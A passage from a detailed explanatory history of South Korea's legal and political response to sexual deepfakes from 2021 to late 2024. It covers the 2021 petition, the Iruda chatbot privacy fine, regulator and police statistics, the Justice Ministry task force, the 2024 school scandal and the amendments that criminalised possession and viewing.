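The reply did not address the main gap in the law. The petitioner had asked the government to punish people who watched the fakes, and Ko said police were pursuing those who bought, possessed or viewed "illegal sexual exploitation materials". Police could do this for sexual images of children and secretly filmed images, but not for deepfakes of adult singers. The Korean Bar Association had pointed out this gap after the 2020 reform, according to IANS. It had called for penalties for consumers and a duty on domestic and foreign internet companies to delete the material.

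Article 14-2 did not change afterward. In August 2024 its penalties were the same, and possession was still legal. The text of the Sexual Violence Punishment Act in force on 1 July 2022, published by 법제처, lists its latest amendment as one from September 2021 that only reflected a change to another law. The January amendment on deletion is also very unlikely to have resulted from the petition, because it dates from the month in which people were signing and Ko described it as already done.

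Police did gain one new power that year. From September 2021 they could investigate undercover, although until June 2025 only in cases with child victims. By September 2024 they had carried out 515 such investigations and arrested 1,415 people. Woo's *HYBE intensifies efforts against AI deepfake exploitation with new reporting system* describes all of these as deepfake cases, which is unlikely. According to AP's *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*, a lawmaker's office counted only 87 people indicted for deepfake crimes since 2021. Most of the arrests were probably for other sexual offences against minors.

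The 2020 law may have weakened the petition. By early 2021 officials could point to a deepfake offence, which they had lacked a year earlier, and to a police campaign to enforce it, and few courts had yet tested the law. The petitioner also went to the Blue House, which owed signatories a reply, whereas a petition on the Assembly's own site would have gone to a committee that could write a bill.

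### The Iruda chatbot

The deepfake petition appeared during a scandal over another use of AI. Iruda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot from the Korean company ScatterLab, also called Lee Luda in English, had the character of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Some sent it sexually abusive messages, and others complained that its replies were vulgar, racist, homophobic and insulting to disabled people. ScatterLab took it offline in January 2021.

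Reporters also looked into where Iruda's training data had come from, and on 12 January the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, opened an investigation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* sets out the commission's findings. ScatterLab had used two of its other apps to collect users' messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. It trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing or encrypting their names, phone numbers and addresses. Iruda replied to users by picking a message from a database of about 100 million that women in their twenties had written to other people.

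ScatterLab argued that its users had agreed to this when they logged in to the apps and accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development". The commission decided that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words, so users had not given explicit consent. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that still contained 22 people's given names and 34 locations. It had not checked its users' ages, and it was accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

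On 28 April the commission fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won, about 92,900 dollars, for eight violations. The case took about 100 days, according to Jo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, and was the first in which the commission penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The fine came to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages ScatterLab had used. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed and that the debate had been more intense than in any earlier case.

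Public complaints led to a penalty within four months, without a petition or a new law, because the regulator already had the powers it needed and the company was in South Korea. Police and regulators dealing with deepfakes often had neither advantage. The fine covered only part of what had upset people, because the Personal Information Protection Act governs how companies handle data. The commission could not use the Act against the chatbot's insults or users' sexual abuse of the chatbot.

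Some politicians concluded that AI needed its own rules. In September 2021 Kim Sang-hee, a deputy speaker of the Assembly, pointed out that the Basic Act on Intelligent Informatization already let the government restrict or suspend a technology, but only if it threatened people's lives or physical safety. The government had never used this power. Kim wanted to extend it to serious mental and financial harm, citing sexual deepfakes as the reason, according to Cha's *1400 Cases of 'Fake Pornographic' Deepfakes... Kim Sang-hee Calls for Technology Regulation*. Earlier that year police had arrested a man for making and selling custom deepfakes of about 70 celebrities and ordinary people.

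### More images and few police reports

Kim's argument drew on figures from the KCSC, which asks websites to delete sexual deepfakes and asks Korean internet providers to block the pages if the sites do not. The number of these requests roughly doubled every year. The Gyeonggi Women and Family Foundation presents the KCSC figures alongside two sets of police figures in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (2025).

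| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCSC removal requests for sexual deepfakes | 473 | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 |
| Deepfake crimes reported to police | no figure | 156 | 160 | 180 |
| Deepfake offences in the police crime statistics | no figure | 259 | 170 | 168 |

The KCSC made 12 requests for every report to the police in 2021 and 40 in 2023. The figures in the bottom row, which also include threats to distribute images, fell by a third. The 2020 figure is uncertain because Cha gives 548 cases for late June to December of that year.

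The number of removal requests reflects images and pages, so it is a poor measure of how many people suffered, since one singer can appear in a great many videos. It also depends on how hard the regulator looks. However, Asia Economy's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant* reports that the KCSC had hardly any more monitoring staff at the end of the period than at the start, so extra staff cannot explain the rise.

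Little of this reached the public. In 2023 government complaint websites received an average of 30 complaints a month about deepfake sex crimes, as Ahn (2024) reported in *Complaints on deepfake sex crimes surge in South Korea*. Members of the Assembly were still proposing changes to the sex-crime laws, but not always about deepfakes. In May 2022 the lawmaker Min Hyung-bae put forward a bill to punish sexual acts against avatars, the characters that represent users in virtual worlds, as Lim described in *Are Avatar Sexual Crimes in the Virtual Metaverse Also Punishable?*

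The 2021 petitioner wrote about celebrities, who were the main targets on open websites. The American company Security Hero examined 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023 and found that 53 per cent of the people in the pornographic ones were South Korean and 99 per cent were women. According to 이 (2024), 58 per cent were singers and 33 per cent were actors, and one Korean singer appeared in about 1,595 videos.

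Of the 527 victims known to the police from cases reported between 2021 and 2023, 315 were teenagers and most of the others were in their twenties, according to The Star's *police six in 10 victims of deepfake sexual crimes are minors* (2024). About three quarters of the suspects in 2023 were also teenagers, as Lee (2024) reported in *More Koreans fall victim to deepfake sex crimes*.

These figures probably describe two different crimes. Strangers make fakes of famous women for open websites, where a regulator can find them, while boys make fakes of people they know and show them to friends in closed chat rooms, where the KCSC cannot see them. The police figures for 2021 to 2023 already showed the pattern that caused a national scandal in August 2024.

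### Why few cases reached court

Many victims could not report the crime because they did not know about it. Offenders copied women's photographs from social media or messaging profiles, and the women received no notice. Between 2021 and 2023, the KCSC's staff found 84.3 per cent of the sexual deepfakes it acted on, and complaints accounted for only 14.7 per cent, according to Asia Economy's *Only 2% of illegal obscene materials deleted*. Meanwhile, the price of a commissioned fake had fallen to about 50,000 won, or 40 dollars, and apps were starting to make fakes automatically.

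The law required intent to distribute, so even when a woman found a fake of herself and went to the police, a man with the file on his phone could say he had made it for himself. Police made arrests in 48 per cent of cases involving faked sexual images in 2023, a far lower rate than for other digital sex crimes, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024).

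The images were usually on foreign servers, and the KCSC had no authority over those servers. Between June 2020 and April 2024, only 2.3 per cent of the sexual deepfakes it acted on were deleted. It could have Korean providers block the rest, but anyone who disguised their location could still view them.

Telegram was the hardest company to reach, and the KCSC was slow to try. From January 2020 the KCSC kept a list of foreign platforms that had agreed to cooperate with its requests. The list grew from five companies to eleven, and on average they complied with 88 per cent of requests. Asia Economy's *Despite Experiencing the 'N번방' Case, 방심위 Failed to Seek Cooperation from Telegram* reported that the KCSC did not ask Telegram to join until October 2022, after setting up a division for international cooperation. Telegram did not answer the request. The newspaper put the delay at two years,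 but it was closer to three, because the press had exposed the Nth Room in late 2019.

In February 2020 the KCSC had asked Telegram to take action on 133 chat rooms, and Telegram deleted 87 of them, so seeking its cooperation sooner might have helped. But even regular cooperation would have had a limited effect, because the KCSC could only request the removal of material it had found. It sent Telegram 28 requests about digital sex crimes of all kinds in 2021, 59 in 2022 and 161 in 2023, far fewer than the thousands it sent elsewhere.

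The few offenders who went to court seldom went to prison for deepfakes alone. Lee's article of August 2024 counted 71 rulings in deepfake cases between 2020 and 2023, including appeals. Courts suspended the sentence in 35 and sent the defendant to prison in 36, but only five of those prison sentences were for deepfakes alone. The rest also covered other sex crimes. According to figures AP obtained, fewer than a third of the 87 people indicted since 2021 went to prison. Chang, a specialist, told NPR that many judges thought the damage was less severe than in crimes involving physical contact.

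### What the entertainment agencies did

Unlike a schoolgirl, a K-pop agency had lawyers, staff to search for fakes, and press coverage of its complaints. For most of this period, agencies acted one case at a time, as MLD did in January 2021, by threatening to sue or asking the police to investigate.

K-pop agencies became more organised only after the scandal of August 2024. JYP, YG and Cube announced action against deepfakes that September, and HYBE, the company behind BTS, set up a website where fans could report them. Music Business Worldwide's *HYBE partners with South Korean police to combat deepfake crimes* reports that HYBE signed an agreement with the police force of northern Gyeonggi Province on 26 February 2025. Six weeks later the force announced that it had caught eight people suspected of making and distributing fakes of HYBE's artists. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Eight apprehended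 for allegedly creating, distributing deepfake porn featuring HYBE artists* (2025) reports that police had arrested six of them for running Telegram chat rooms. HYBE promised never to settle with offenders.

The arrests cast some doubt on what police and regulators had said for years, that they could not reach offenders who used foreign platforms. Investigators identified people on Telegram when they had a determined complainant and had made the case a priority. But the eight were only suspects at that point, and the police may already have been working on the case before the agreement. By 2025 the police also had stronger laws to use.

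### The Justice Ministry's task force

Between the 2021 petition and the 2024 scandal, the most detailed proposals for changing the law came from inside the government. The Ministry of Justice had formed a task force on digital sex crimes in April 2020 and closed it in February 2021. On 27 July 2021 the ministry opened a larger one, whose assignments included studying deepfakes. The minister, Park Beom-kye, admitted that the state's response since the Nth Room case had fallen short even though parliament had changed some of the laws, according to 손 of the legal newspaper 한국법률일보.

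Its head was Seo Ji-hyun, a prosecutor whose public account in 2018 of sexual harassment by a superior had started South Korea's #MeToo movement. The ministry also appointed a panel of outside experts, which wrote official proposals and grew to 22 members under the film director Byun Young-joo. The panel included campaigners from Team Flame and ReSET, groups that had tracked and exposed Telegram chat rooms. The singer HA:TFELT also joined, because female K-pop singers were the main victims of deepfakes.

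The panel made eleven recommendations by April 2022. Those from March and April of that year dealt mainly with what happens after police open a case:

- The sixth would protect victims in court. Victims could choose how to testify, for instance by video link, and lawyers could not ask about sexual history unrelated to the case. The court would sit in private when it examined the images, and each person who had to see them would use a separate screen.
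- The seventh, which 김 described in 한국법률일보, would change how police seize images. Police normally copy a file as evidence. The panel wanted the law to let them copy it and then delete the suspect's original. It also wanted courts to be able to order that a file be preserved until a warrant arrived.
- The eighth would remove "sexual shame" from the sex-crime laws. Courts ask what an ordinary person would feel, but investigators were still asking victims whether they had felt ashamed, as 한국법률일보 reported.
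- The ninth would oblige courts to confiscate the images, the devices and any profits. Police could also search for and seize plainly illegal images in an emergency without a warrant.

The seventh recommendation also urged the government to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, which makes it easier for investigators to obtain evidence held in other countries. By January 2022, 66 countries had signed it. Joining was the panel's main proposal for dealing with foreign platforms, although it could help only where the other country belonged to the convention.

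In early May 2022 the ministry published the recommendations as a booklet for parliament, the courts, the police and other ministries, according to Kim's *Ministry of Justice Publishes Booklet Compiling Recommendations to Eradicate Digital Sex Crimes*. President Yoon took office the same week. At about 4 p.m. on 16 May, while Seo was on her way to a committee meeting, the ministry told her to return to her former branch office the next day. She resigned, and 17 of the 22 panel members followed two days later, calling the order a "purge" in a statement quoted in Kim's *Ministry of Justice Senior Advisors Protest Seo Ji-hyun Prosecutor's Return Appointment*. The ministry said it had weighed the need for such secondments and the workload of prosecutors in the field, the Kyunghyang Shinmun reported.

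The panel had planned to spend its remaining three months checking whether the Assembly and the ministries were carrying out its proposals. Lee's *Digital sex crime task force members resign as #MeToo prosecutor leaves* reports that some of the eleven proposals had already led to laws. No one in government still had the job of pressing for the rest. The Blue House petition site closed the same month, so campaigners lost both the experts inside the ministry and their best-known way of reaching the president.

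Parliament later adopted some of the proposals, including rules on confiscating profits, which it passed in late 2024, more than two years after the ninth recommendation. The phrase "sexual desire or shame" was still in Article 14-2 in September 2024. The Council of Europe formally invited South Korea to join the Budapest Convention in 2023, but the country had still not joined in August 2026. That month, a Seoul police officer repeated the panel's advice at a forum, according to *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (The Korea Times, 2026).

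In September 2024 the opposition lawmaker Park Eun-jung proposed six bills against deepfakes and called them the "Seo Ji-hyun Act". According to Asia Economy's *Emphasizing 'Han Dong-hoon Responsibility Theory' Over Deepfake Sexual Crimes*, she blamed Han Dong-hoon, by then leader of the governing party, for disbanding the task force when he was justice minister. The charge is not quite accurate, because Han was still a nominee when the ministry sent Seo her order, but the resigning panel members also connected Seo's removal with his arrival.

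## The school deepfake scandal of August 2024

Police figures on deepfake crime already included many teenagers, but few people noticed until the last week of August 2024, when anonymous users published a list of schools whose pupils had supposedly appeared in sexual deepfakes. Two university cases and a newspaper report about a Telegram channel had already made the subject familiar.

### The Seoul National University case

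In 2021 a South Korean doctoral student abroad began receiving faked nude images of herself on Telegram, along with videos of men masturbating. The senders had copied her face from her messaging profile, and a screenshot showed the fakes in a chat room with 42 members. Other women from Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious, found that they were also victims. According to the May 2024 newspaper editorial *Stop digital character assassination*, some went to four police stations, which all turned them away because the suspects would be hard to trace. CNN (2025) reported that police had opened inquiries for other students but closed them within months for the same reason.

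The women turned to Won Eun-ji, a journalist and one of the two members of Team Flame, which had exposed the Nth Room. Won posed as a man in his thirties, joined the chat room and spent about two years winning the main offender's trust. According to Cho, in *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes*, she arranged to meet him in southern Seoul on 3 April 2024, and police arrested him there. By then, the police's National Office of Investigation had ordered the Seoul force's cyber unit to take up the case.

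The press reported the arrest on 20 May, and Asia Economy's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed* credited the journalists with the decisive role. The man and another graduate had made about 2,000 fakes between July 2021 and April 2024. The Gyeonggi Women and Family Foundation puts the number of victims at 61, including 12 who had attended the university. On 30 October a court sentenced the two men to ten and four years in prison. Ten years was then the heaviest sentence any court had imposed for such crimes. According to The Star's *Men jailed over deepfake porn* (2024), the judges said the victims had lived in fear until the men's arrest, "suspecting all male acquaintances".

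Parliament passed no deepfake law in the three months after the case became public. By the time most people heard of it, the main offenders were in custody, and women with no link to the university had little reason to think they were in the images.

### Inha University and the Telegram channel

On 19 August, police in Incheon confirmed that they were looking for the operator of a Telegram room with sexual deepfakes of students at Inha University (*Police probe Telegram chat room sharing explicit photos of Inha University students*). A victim had exposed the room, according to Asia Economy's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus*. It had operated since 2020 and had about 1,200 members, who had shared fakes of at least 30 current and former students, along with the women's phone numbers, student numbers and faked voice recordings. Similar cases had happened before, but this time the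 operator was still at large. Police eventually caught 15 men and identified 17 victims.

Two days later, a reporter from the newspaper *Hankyoreh* followed a link on X to a Telegram channel with more than 220,000 members. Anyone could upload a photograph of a woman there, and a bot would return a fake nude version. After a free trial, each image cost about half a dollar in cryptocurrency. Other reporters soon found rooms for particular universities, schools and military units. One room had more than 900 members, who shared fakes of female soldiers and called the women "munitions".

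### From a list of schools to the president

On Saturday 24 August an anonymous user on X announced "another Nth Room crime". The post had 18 million views by 4 September, according to *Deepfake deluge enrages South Korea* (Perryer, 2024). South Korean feminists added English translations to screenshots from the chat rooms. International K-pop fans called for action and shared advice on exposing such rooms (Malay Mail, 2024). The foreign press began to cover the story within days.

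The unverified list of schools spread on X that weekend. Victims and people who knew them had sent in the schools' names through a Telegram room set up for reports, and by Monday the list had about 300 schools and universities (*Police investigate deepfake porn at schools nationwide*). Student councils told pupils to remove photographs of themselves from the internet, and police opened inquiries in Seoul, Incheon and South Jeolla Province.

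Also on Monday, a schoolboy turned the list into an online map. He built it in two hours after hearing that about five people at his school were victims, according to Asia Economy's *A 3rd Year Middle School Boy Created a 'Deepfake Map' Alone*. The map linked to a support centre in Seoul that offers anonymous counselling. By Thursday it showed more than 500 schools and had received over three million visits, and on Friday it went offline (The Korea Times (2024)).

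President Yoon spoke about the scandal at a cabinet meeting on Tuesday 27 August, two days after the list spread on X. "Anyone can be a victim," he said, and he told the authorities to investigate thoroughly and to improve education. Lee Jung-joo (2024), in *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn as digital sex crime surges*, recorded what else happened that day:

- The Education Ministry asked all 17 regional education offices to look for cases in their schools.
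- The police announced a seven-month crackdown.
- The KCSC said it would double its monitoring staff and seek a hotline to Telegram.
- The opposition Democratic Party promised a task force and heavier penalties.

In August 2024, the government and the ruling People Power Party promised to raise the maximum sentence for sexual deepfakes from five years to seven, as Lim (2024) reported in *South Korea will increase criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes*. Parliament passed the first of several new laws four weeks later.

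The list also had drawbacks. Posts with the names and faces of alleged offenders circulated, and pupils at a listed school could not find out whether the entry was true. Raphael Rashid, a freelance journalist in Seoul, told Perryer that many accounts were third- or fourth-hand and that "we don't know what's real and what's not". Rashid did not doubt that the chat rooms existed or that they had victims.

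### The protests and Telegram's apology

The street protests came after the president's statement and were small at first. Nearly 70 students and campaigners gathered at Gangnam Station in Seoul on 29 August, according to The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024). Activists in eye masks demonstrated the next day with posters calling the state an accomplice, and the small left-wing Progressive Party joined a protest on 31 August. By early October thousands of young women had taken part in demonstrations, AP reported. The first march of 2018 came before most of the government's promises, but in 2024 the main parties had already promised tougher laws.

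Women's groups therefore focused on what those promises left out. In a joint statement they called sexism the root cause and blamed Yoon, who had said that structural sexism no longer existed. The post of gender equality minister had been vacant since February, and the government's draft budget cut funding for the state centre that deletes such images, according to NPR. At the rally on 6 September, Kim Yeo-jin said similar abuse kept returning despite so many laws because officials had treated it as a series of crimes and ignored the inequality between men and women behind it.

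On 2 September, Woo Jong-soo, the head of the National Office of Investigation, announced a preliminary inquiry into Telegram on suspicion of aiding and abetting sexual deepfakes. It was the first South Korean investigation of the company. The police wanted to work with Interpol and the French authorities, who had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August, according to *South Korean police launch preliminary probe into Telegram* (Lee Jung-joo, 2024).

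Telegram apologised within two days. It called the situation "unfortunate", told the KCSC it was sorry for any "miscommunication", and deleted 25 videos at the regulator's request (DW's *South Korea* (2024)). It did not apologise for the harm to victims, and 25 videos were very few compared with the nearly 6,500 requests about sexual deepfakes that the KCSC had recorded from January to July. Still, this was more cooperation than in 2022, when Telegram did not answer the KCSC's invitation to cooperate. At the end of September, it promised zero tolerance of illegal deepfakes. The arrest of Telegram's founder probably did more to change its attitude than South Korean pressure, though the two came too close together to separate their effects.

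### Why 2024 was different from 2021

The 2021 petition against deepfakes of K-pop singers had led to no new law. The Gyeonggi foundation says deepfakes drew little interest in earlier years because most known victims were entertainers and many people thought faked images did less direct harm than physical abuse.

The victims in 2024 were pupils, teachers, students and soldiers, and a few photographs on social media were enough to make someone a target. The suspects were often boys in the same classroom. Chang Dahye, a criminologist, told NPR that people victimised by someone they know lose trust in their whole community. The scandal also affected girls who had never seen a fake of themselves. One 17-year-old told AP that she had deleted all her photographs from Instagram and kept her distance from boys she did not know well. New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse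 in South Korea* reports that a 12-year-old girl asked a teacher whether someone could make a deepfake from a picture on her private account.

Parents who had never heard of Telegram could look up their child's school. Officials had described the problem in annual national totals, but now head teachers or local police had to answer questions about individual schools. By contrast, the 2021 petition concerned singers with whom few of the signatories had any connection.

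Women's groups objected that the outrage centred on schoolgirls and overlooked the abuse of adult women. The university cases support this objection. The Seoul National University case had 61 victims and had been thoroughly investigated, yet politicians acted only when schoolchildren appeared to be at risk. The victims' age may not be the only reason they acted then, because the Inha case, the *Hankyoreh* report and Durov's arrest all came in the same week as the list or just before it.

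### What the Education Ministry found

The Ministry of Education's first count of deepfake cases in schools covered January to 27 August and listed 196 reports and 196 victims, of whom 186 were pupils and ten were teachers. Its second count, released on 9 September, ran to 6 September and listed 434 reports and 617 victims: 588 pupils, 27 teachers and two other staff. High schools accounted for 243 of the reports, middle schools for 179 and elementary schools for 12. Schools had referred 350 cases to the police and asked for help deleting images in 184 (Asia Economy's *Ministry of Education Reports 617 Victims of 'School Deepfake'*).

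Schools reported more cases in ten days than in the previous eight months. Most of the new reports probably concerned older cases that came to light because the ministry had asked about them and victims now expected to be taken seriously. The threefold rise in victims also overstates the change. The first count lists the same number of victims as reports, which suggests that the ministry assumed one victim per report. The new reports averaged nearly two victims each.

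Between 5 and 27 November, the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice surveyed 2,145 pupils in the first two years of middle and high school for the ministry, online or by phone. The ministry published the results on 11 December. Of the pupils, 97.2 per cent knew about the scandal and 75 per cent said it had made them anxious (85.9 per cent of girls and 63.1 per cent of boys). As reasons, 76 per cent chose the possibility of becoming victims without knowing it, and 45.4 per cent chose the possibility that someone they knew was an offender.

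Nearly nine in ten pupils called sexual deepfakes a crime that deserves punishment. But when asked why others made them, 54.8 per cent said "as a joke", the most common answer, and 13.6 per cent put some of the blame on people who had not looked after their own photographs. The survey took place three months after a national scandal, so pupils may have given the answers they thought adults wanted.

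The survey also gives an idea of how many cases schools never heard about. Of the pupils surveyed, 2.8 per cent, or about 60, said that someone had used their image in a sexual deepfake at least once. The ministry's 588 pupils were roughly one in 9,000 of South Korea's five million or so schoolchildren. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey left out younger children and asked about any time in the past, and some pupils may have misjudged what had happened to them. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

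By the time the ministry published the survey, eight days after Yoon declared martial law, the public had turned to other things. The Gyeonggi foundation observes that the issue lost public attention during the impeachment and change of government that followed.

### The dispute over scale

The *Hankyoreh*'s figure of 220,000 was the number of members in one channel that made images to order. The count did not establish how many members had ordered a fake, how many women the fakes depicted or how many members were Korean. Others soon interpreted the figure differently. Human Rights Watch described the channel as a group "sharing these images". One X user compared its membership with the country's 260,000 taxis and concluded that a woman was almost as likely to meet a sex criminal as a cab. This comparison assumed that every member was a man in South Korea.

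Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the small Reform Party, objected to this on 28 August at a meeting of the committee for science, ICT and broadcasting. He said that foreign developers had built the channel, its members came from all over the world and the threat was "being overestimated". He also feared excessive regulation, and mentioned a teenager in Gwangju whom police had investigated as soon as someone reported him. Park Ji-hyun, who had exposed the Nth Room with Won and later helped lead the Democratic Party, replied that a politician should think first about preventing more victims. Asia Economy reported both views in *Lee Jun-seok "Deepfake Sexual Crimes Not That Serious"*.

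Lee was right that the figure did not measure the number of offenders in South Korea, although he did not estimate the Korean share. Smaller counts were more informative. Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools* found ten regional rooms, with 8,397 members in total, where men shared fakes of women they knew. Some members may have belonged to several rooms. *Police launch internal probe into Telegram* (우, 2024) reported that on 2 September the police spoke of potentially tens of thousands of offenders. By 25 October the police had arrested 506 suspects that year, 411 of them teenagers.

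Four sets of official figures, which the Gyeonggi foundation brings together, show how the year turned out.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake crimes reported to police | 180 | 964 (to 25 October) |
| Deepfake offences in the police crime statistics | 168 | 550 |
| KCSC removal requests for sexual deepfakes | 7,187 | 23,107 |
| Faked-image cases at the state support centre | 423 | 1,384 |

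The numbers cannot be added or compared, since they measure different things and a single victim may appear in all four rows. The crime statistics probably leave out many of the school cases, because police can record a deepfake of a minor as child sexual exploitation instead. The foundation also gives 1,807 as the number of deepfake victims the support centre helped in 2024, but that figure comes from an August 2025 announcement about "the past year", so it more likely covers the twelve months to that summer.

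Part of the rise in 2024 came from the scandal, because more victims came forward and the KCSC had more staff searching. But the rise had begun earlier. Police received 297 reports from January to July, already far more than in all of 2023, and the KCSC made four times as many requests in those months as it had a year before. The support centre had heard from 781 victims by 25 August, the day the list of schools spread, and more than a third of them were minors. So Lee was wrong to conclude from one misleading number that people were worrying too much.

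## The deepfake laws passed between September and December 2024

Members of the National Assembly began filing deepfake bills on 27 August 2024, the day President Yoon told the authorities to investigate the school scandal. Asia Economy reported that five of that day's bills would amend the Sexual Violence Punishment Act. All five came from the opposition Democratic Party, which held a majority of seats, and aimed to bring faked images under the same rules as filmed ones. Within a month, parliament passed the main amendment with no votes against.

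### Fifty-four bills in four weeks

By 4 September, National Assembly members had filed 28 bills, 18 of them to amend the Sexual Violence Punishment Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Rush to Propose Multiple Legislations*. By 20 September there were 54, according to BizHanKook's *Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content*. Of these, 25 would amend the Sexual Violence Punishment Act, 11 the Network Act, eight the law on protecting children and young people from sex crimes, and three the law on support for victims. The rest concerned laws on teachers, schools, probation and court procedure.

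Most of the bills would raise maximum sentences for sexual deepfakes or make it a crime to produce one without meaning to share it, or to possess, buy or watch one. Go Dong-jin of the ruling People Power Party, a former president of Samsung Electronics, wanted the Criminal Act to cover all deepfakes, including non-sexual ones and faked voices, with up to five years in prison.

A few bills dealt with other matters. Cho Eun-hee proposed allowing undercover investigations in cases with adult victims. Park Eun-jung proposed orders that would let investigators preserve or delete images, as the Justice Ministry's expert panel had recommended in 2022. Kim Jang-gyeom proposed requiring large platforms to provide a way to label AI-generated content, with a fine of up to 10 million won (about 7,500 dollars) for those that did not.

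Few bills went beyond punishment, and only one would amend the law on violence in schools. Kim Nam-hee's bill would require online services to block or delete sexual deepfakes, but it would not have covered Telegram, the service at the centre of the scandal, because South Korean law did not count foreign companies like it as service providers.

Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told BizHanKook that minimum sentences would do more than higher maximums, because more than half of the few cases that reached court ended in suspended sentences. A South Korean court can suspend a prison term of up to three years, so a judge can still impose a short term and suspend it after the maximum is raised. She also wanted parliament to drop the intent-to-distribute requirement, because prosecutors found intent hard to prove.

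Parliament could move quickly because much of the drafting had already been done. Most of the 54 bills repeated ones that had lapsed with the previous Assembly in May 2024, and members had discussed punishing possession as early as 2020. Lee Yoon-ho, a professor of police administration, warned that such bills often fail once public attention fades, and he wanted the parties to agree on one proposal before then.

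### The dispute over "knowingly"

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the main amendment on 25 September. Members had worried that someone who stored or opened a video without realising what it was might face an investigation. After a debate, both parties agreed to add the word "knowingly" to the new paragraph on possession and viewing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024).

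Opponents of the word said it did not fit the rest of the law. Before the full Assembly voted on 26 September, the opposition proposed deleting it, and members agreed. They then passed the amendment 241 to 0, with eight abstentions, as The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reported. On the same day the parties fought over bills on broadcasting, strikes and cash payments that Yoon had vetoed, and the opposition failed to revive them.

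The late change confused the press. Two reports republished by Daum News, *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) and *Rival lawmakers pass livelihood bills despite ongoing clash over media, union legislation* (2024), described the protection for unknowing viewers as part of the final law. The Asia Business Daily concluded the opposite, that a person could now face punishment for watching a deepfake without knowing it was one.

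Article 14-2 probably does not make it a crime to keep deepfakes unknowingly, even though it lacks the word "knowingly". Under a general rule in the Criminal Act, a person who does not know the facts that make an act a crime does not commit it, unless a particular law provides otherwise, and Article 14-2 does not. The matching clause on secretly filmed images, in Article 14, has never contained the word "knowingly". If parliament had added it for fakes alone, a court might have inferred that people who unknowingly kept filmed images were guilty. Opponents of the addition who spoke of conflicts with the legal system may have had this in mind.

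The deletion of "knowingly" may still matter in court. Prosecutors must show that a defendant was aware of what he was watching, but South Korean courts find intent if he realised a video was probably illegal and watched it anyway. The word would have given defence lawyers grounds to argue for a stricter test.

### The new Article 14-2

The cabinet approved the amendment on 10 October. The government promulgated it on 16 October and it took effect the same day, 50 days after the first bills were introduced. In 2020, the original Article 14-2 took effect three months after promulgation. The table compares the texts as given in the Gyeonggi foundation's report on deepfake crime, and includes the related offence of threats from Article 14-3.

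| Conduct | Until 15 October 2024 | From 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake against the person's will | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, only with intent to distribute | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the intent |
| Distributing it | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing it online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
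| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing it | No offence | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |
| Using it to threaten someone | Not covered | At least 1 year |

The penalties now match those parliament set for filmed images in May 2020. Courts can still raise the maximum by half for habitually making or distributing fakes, but not for possessing or viewing them.

Some reports misstated the penalties. One of the Daum News articles gave three years in prison or 30 million won (about 22,500 dollars) as the minimum for possessing or watching a deepfake. Both are maximums in the statute, so a judge can impose a small fine. The three-year minimum applies only to people who distribute fakes online for profit, as Daum News' *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn* reported in October.

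### Child victims and the removal of images

Two companion laws passed on the same day as the main amendment. The Gender Equality and Family Committee had approved both on 23 September, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill strengthening punishment for deepfake sex crimes against teens* (2024). The first amended the law on protecting children and young people. It raised the minimum prison sentence for using sexual images of a minor to threaten that minor from one year to three, and from three years to five if the threat forces the victim to do something. The old minimums were the same as those for adult victims.

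The first law also changed how police handle cases with child victims. Police could already work undercover in these cases, and in an emergency they can now begin first and get a higher police office's approval afterwards. When they find sexual images of a child online, they must ask the KCSC without delay to have the images deleted or blocked.

The second law made the state and local governments responsible for removing illegal images and helping victims return to normal life. A national support centre had done this work since 2018 without a clear legal basis. The centres can also ask for the removal of names, addresses and other personal details posted with the images, and the government can request the information it needs to recover its costs from offenders.

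In April 2025 the gender equality ministry used the law to enlarge the national centre and set up regional centres in all 17 provinces and major cities, with one shared telephone number. The Gyeonggi foundation, which runs one of the older centres, points out that services differ greatly between regions. The ministry planned to give each regional centre three staff from 2026, and the foundation thinks most of the other regional centres need two or three more.

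### Undercover police and confiscated profits

On 14 November, 272 of the 273 Assembly members present voted to extend undercover investigations to digital sex crimes against adults, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults*. Until then, an officer could pose as a customer in a chat room that traded deepfakes of schoolgirls, but not in one that traded deepfakes of university students. In the Seoul National University case, a journalist had spent two years undercover, which police could not legally do for adult victims.

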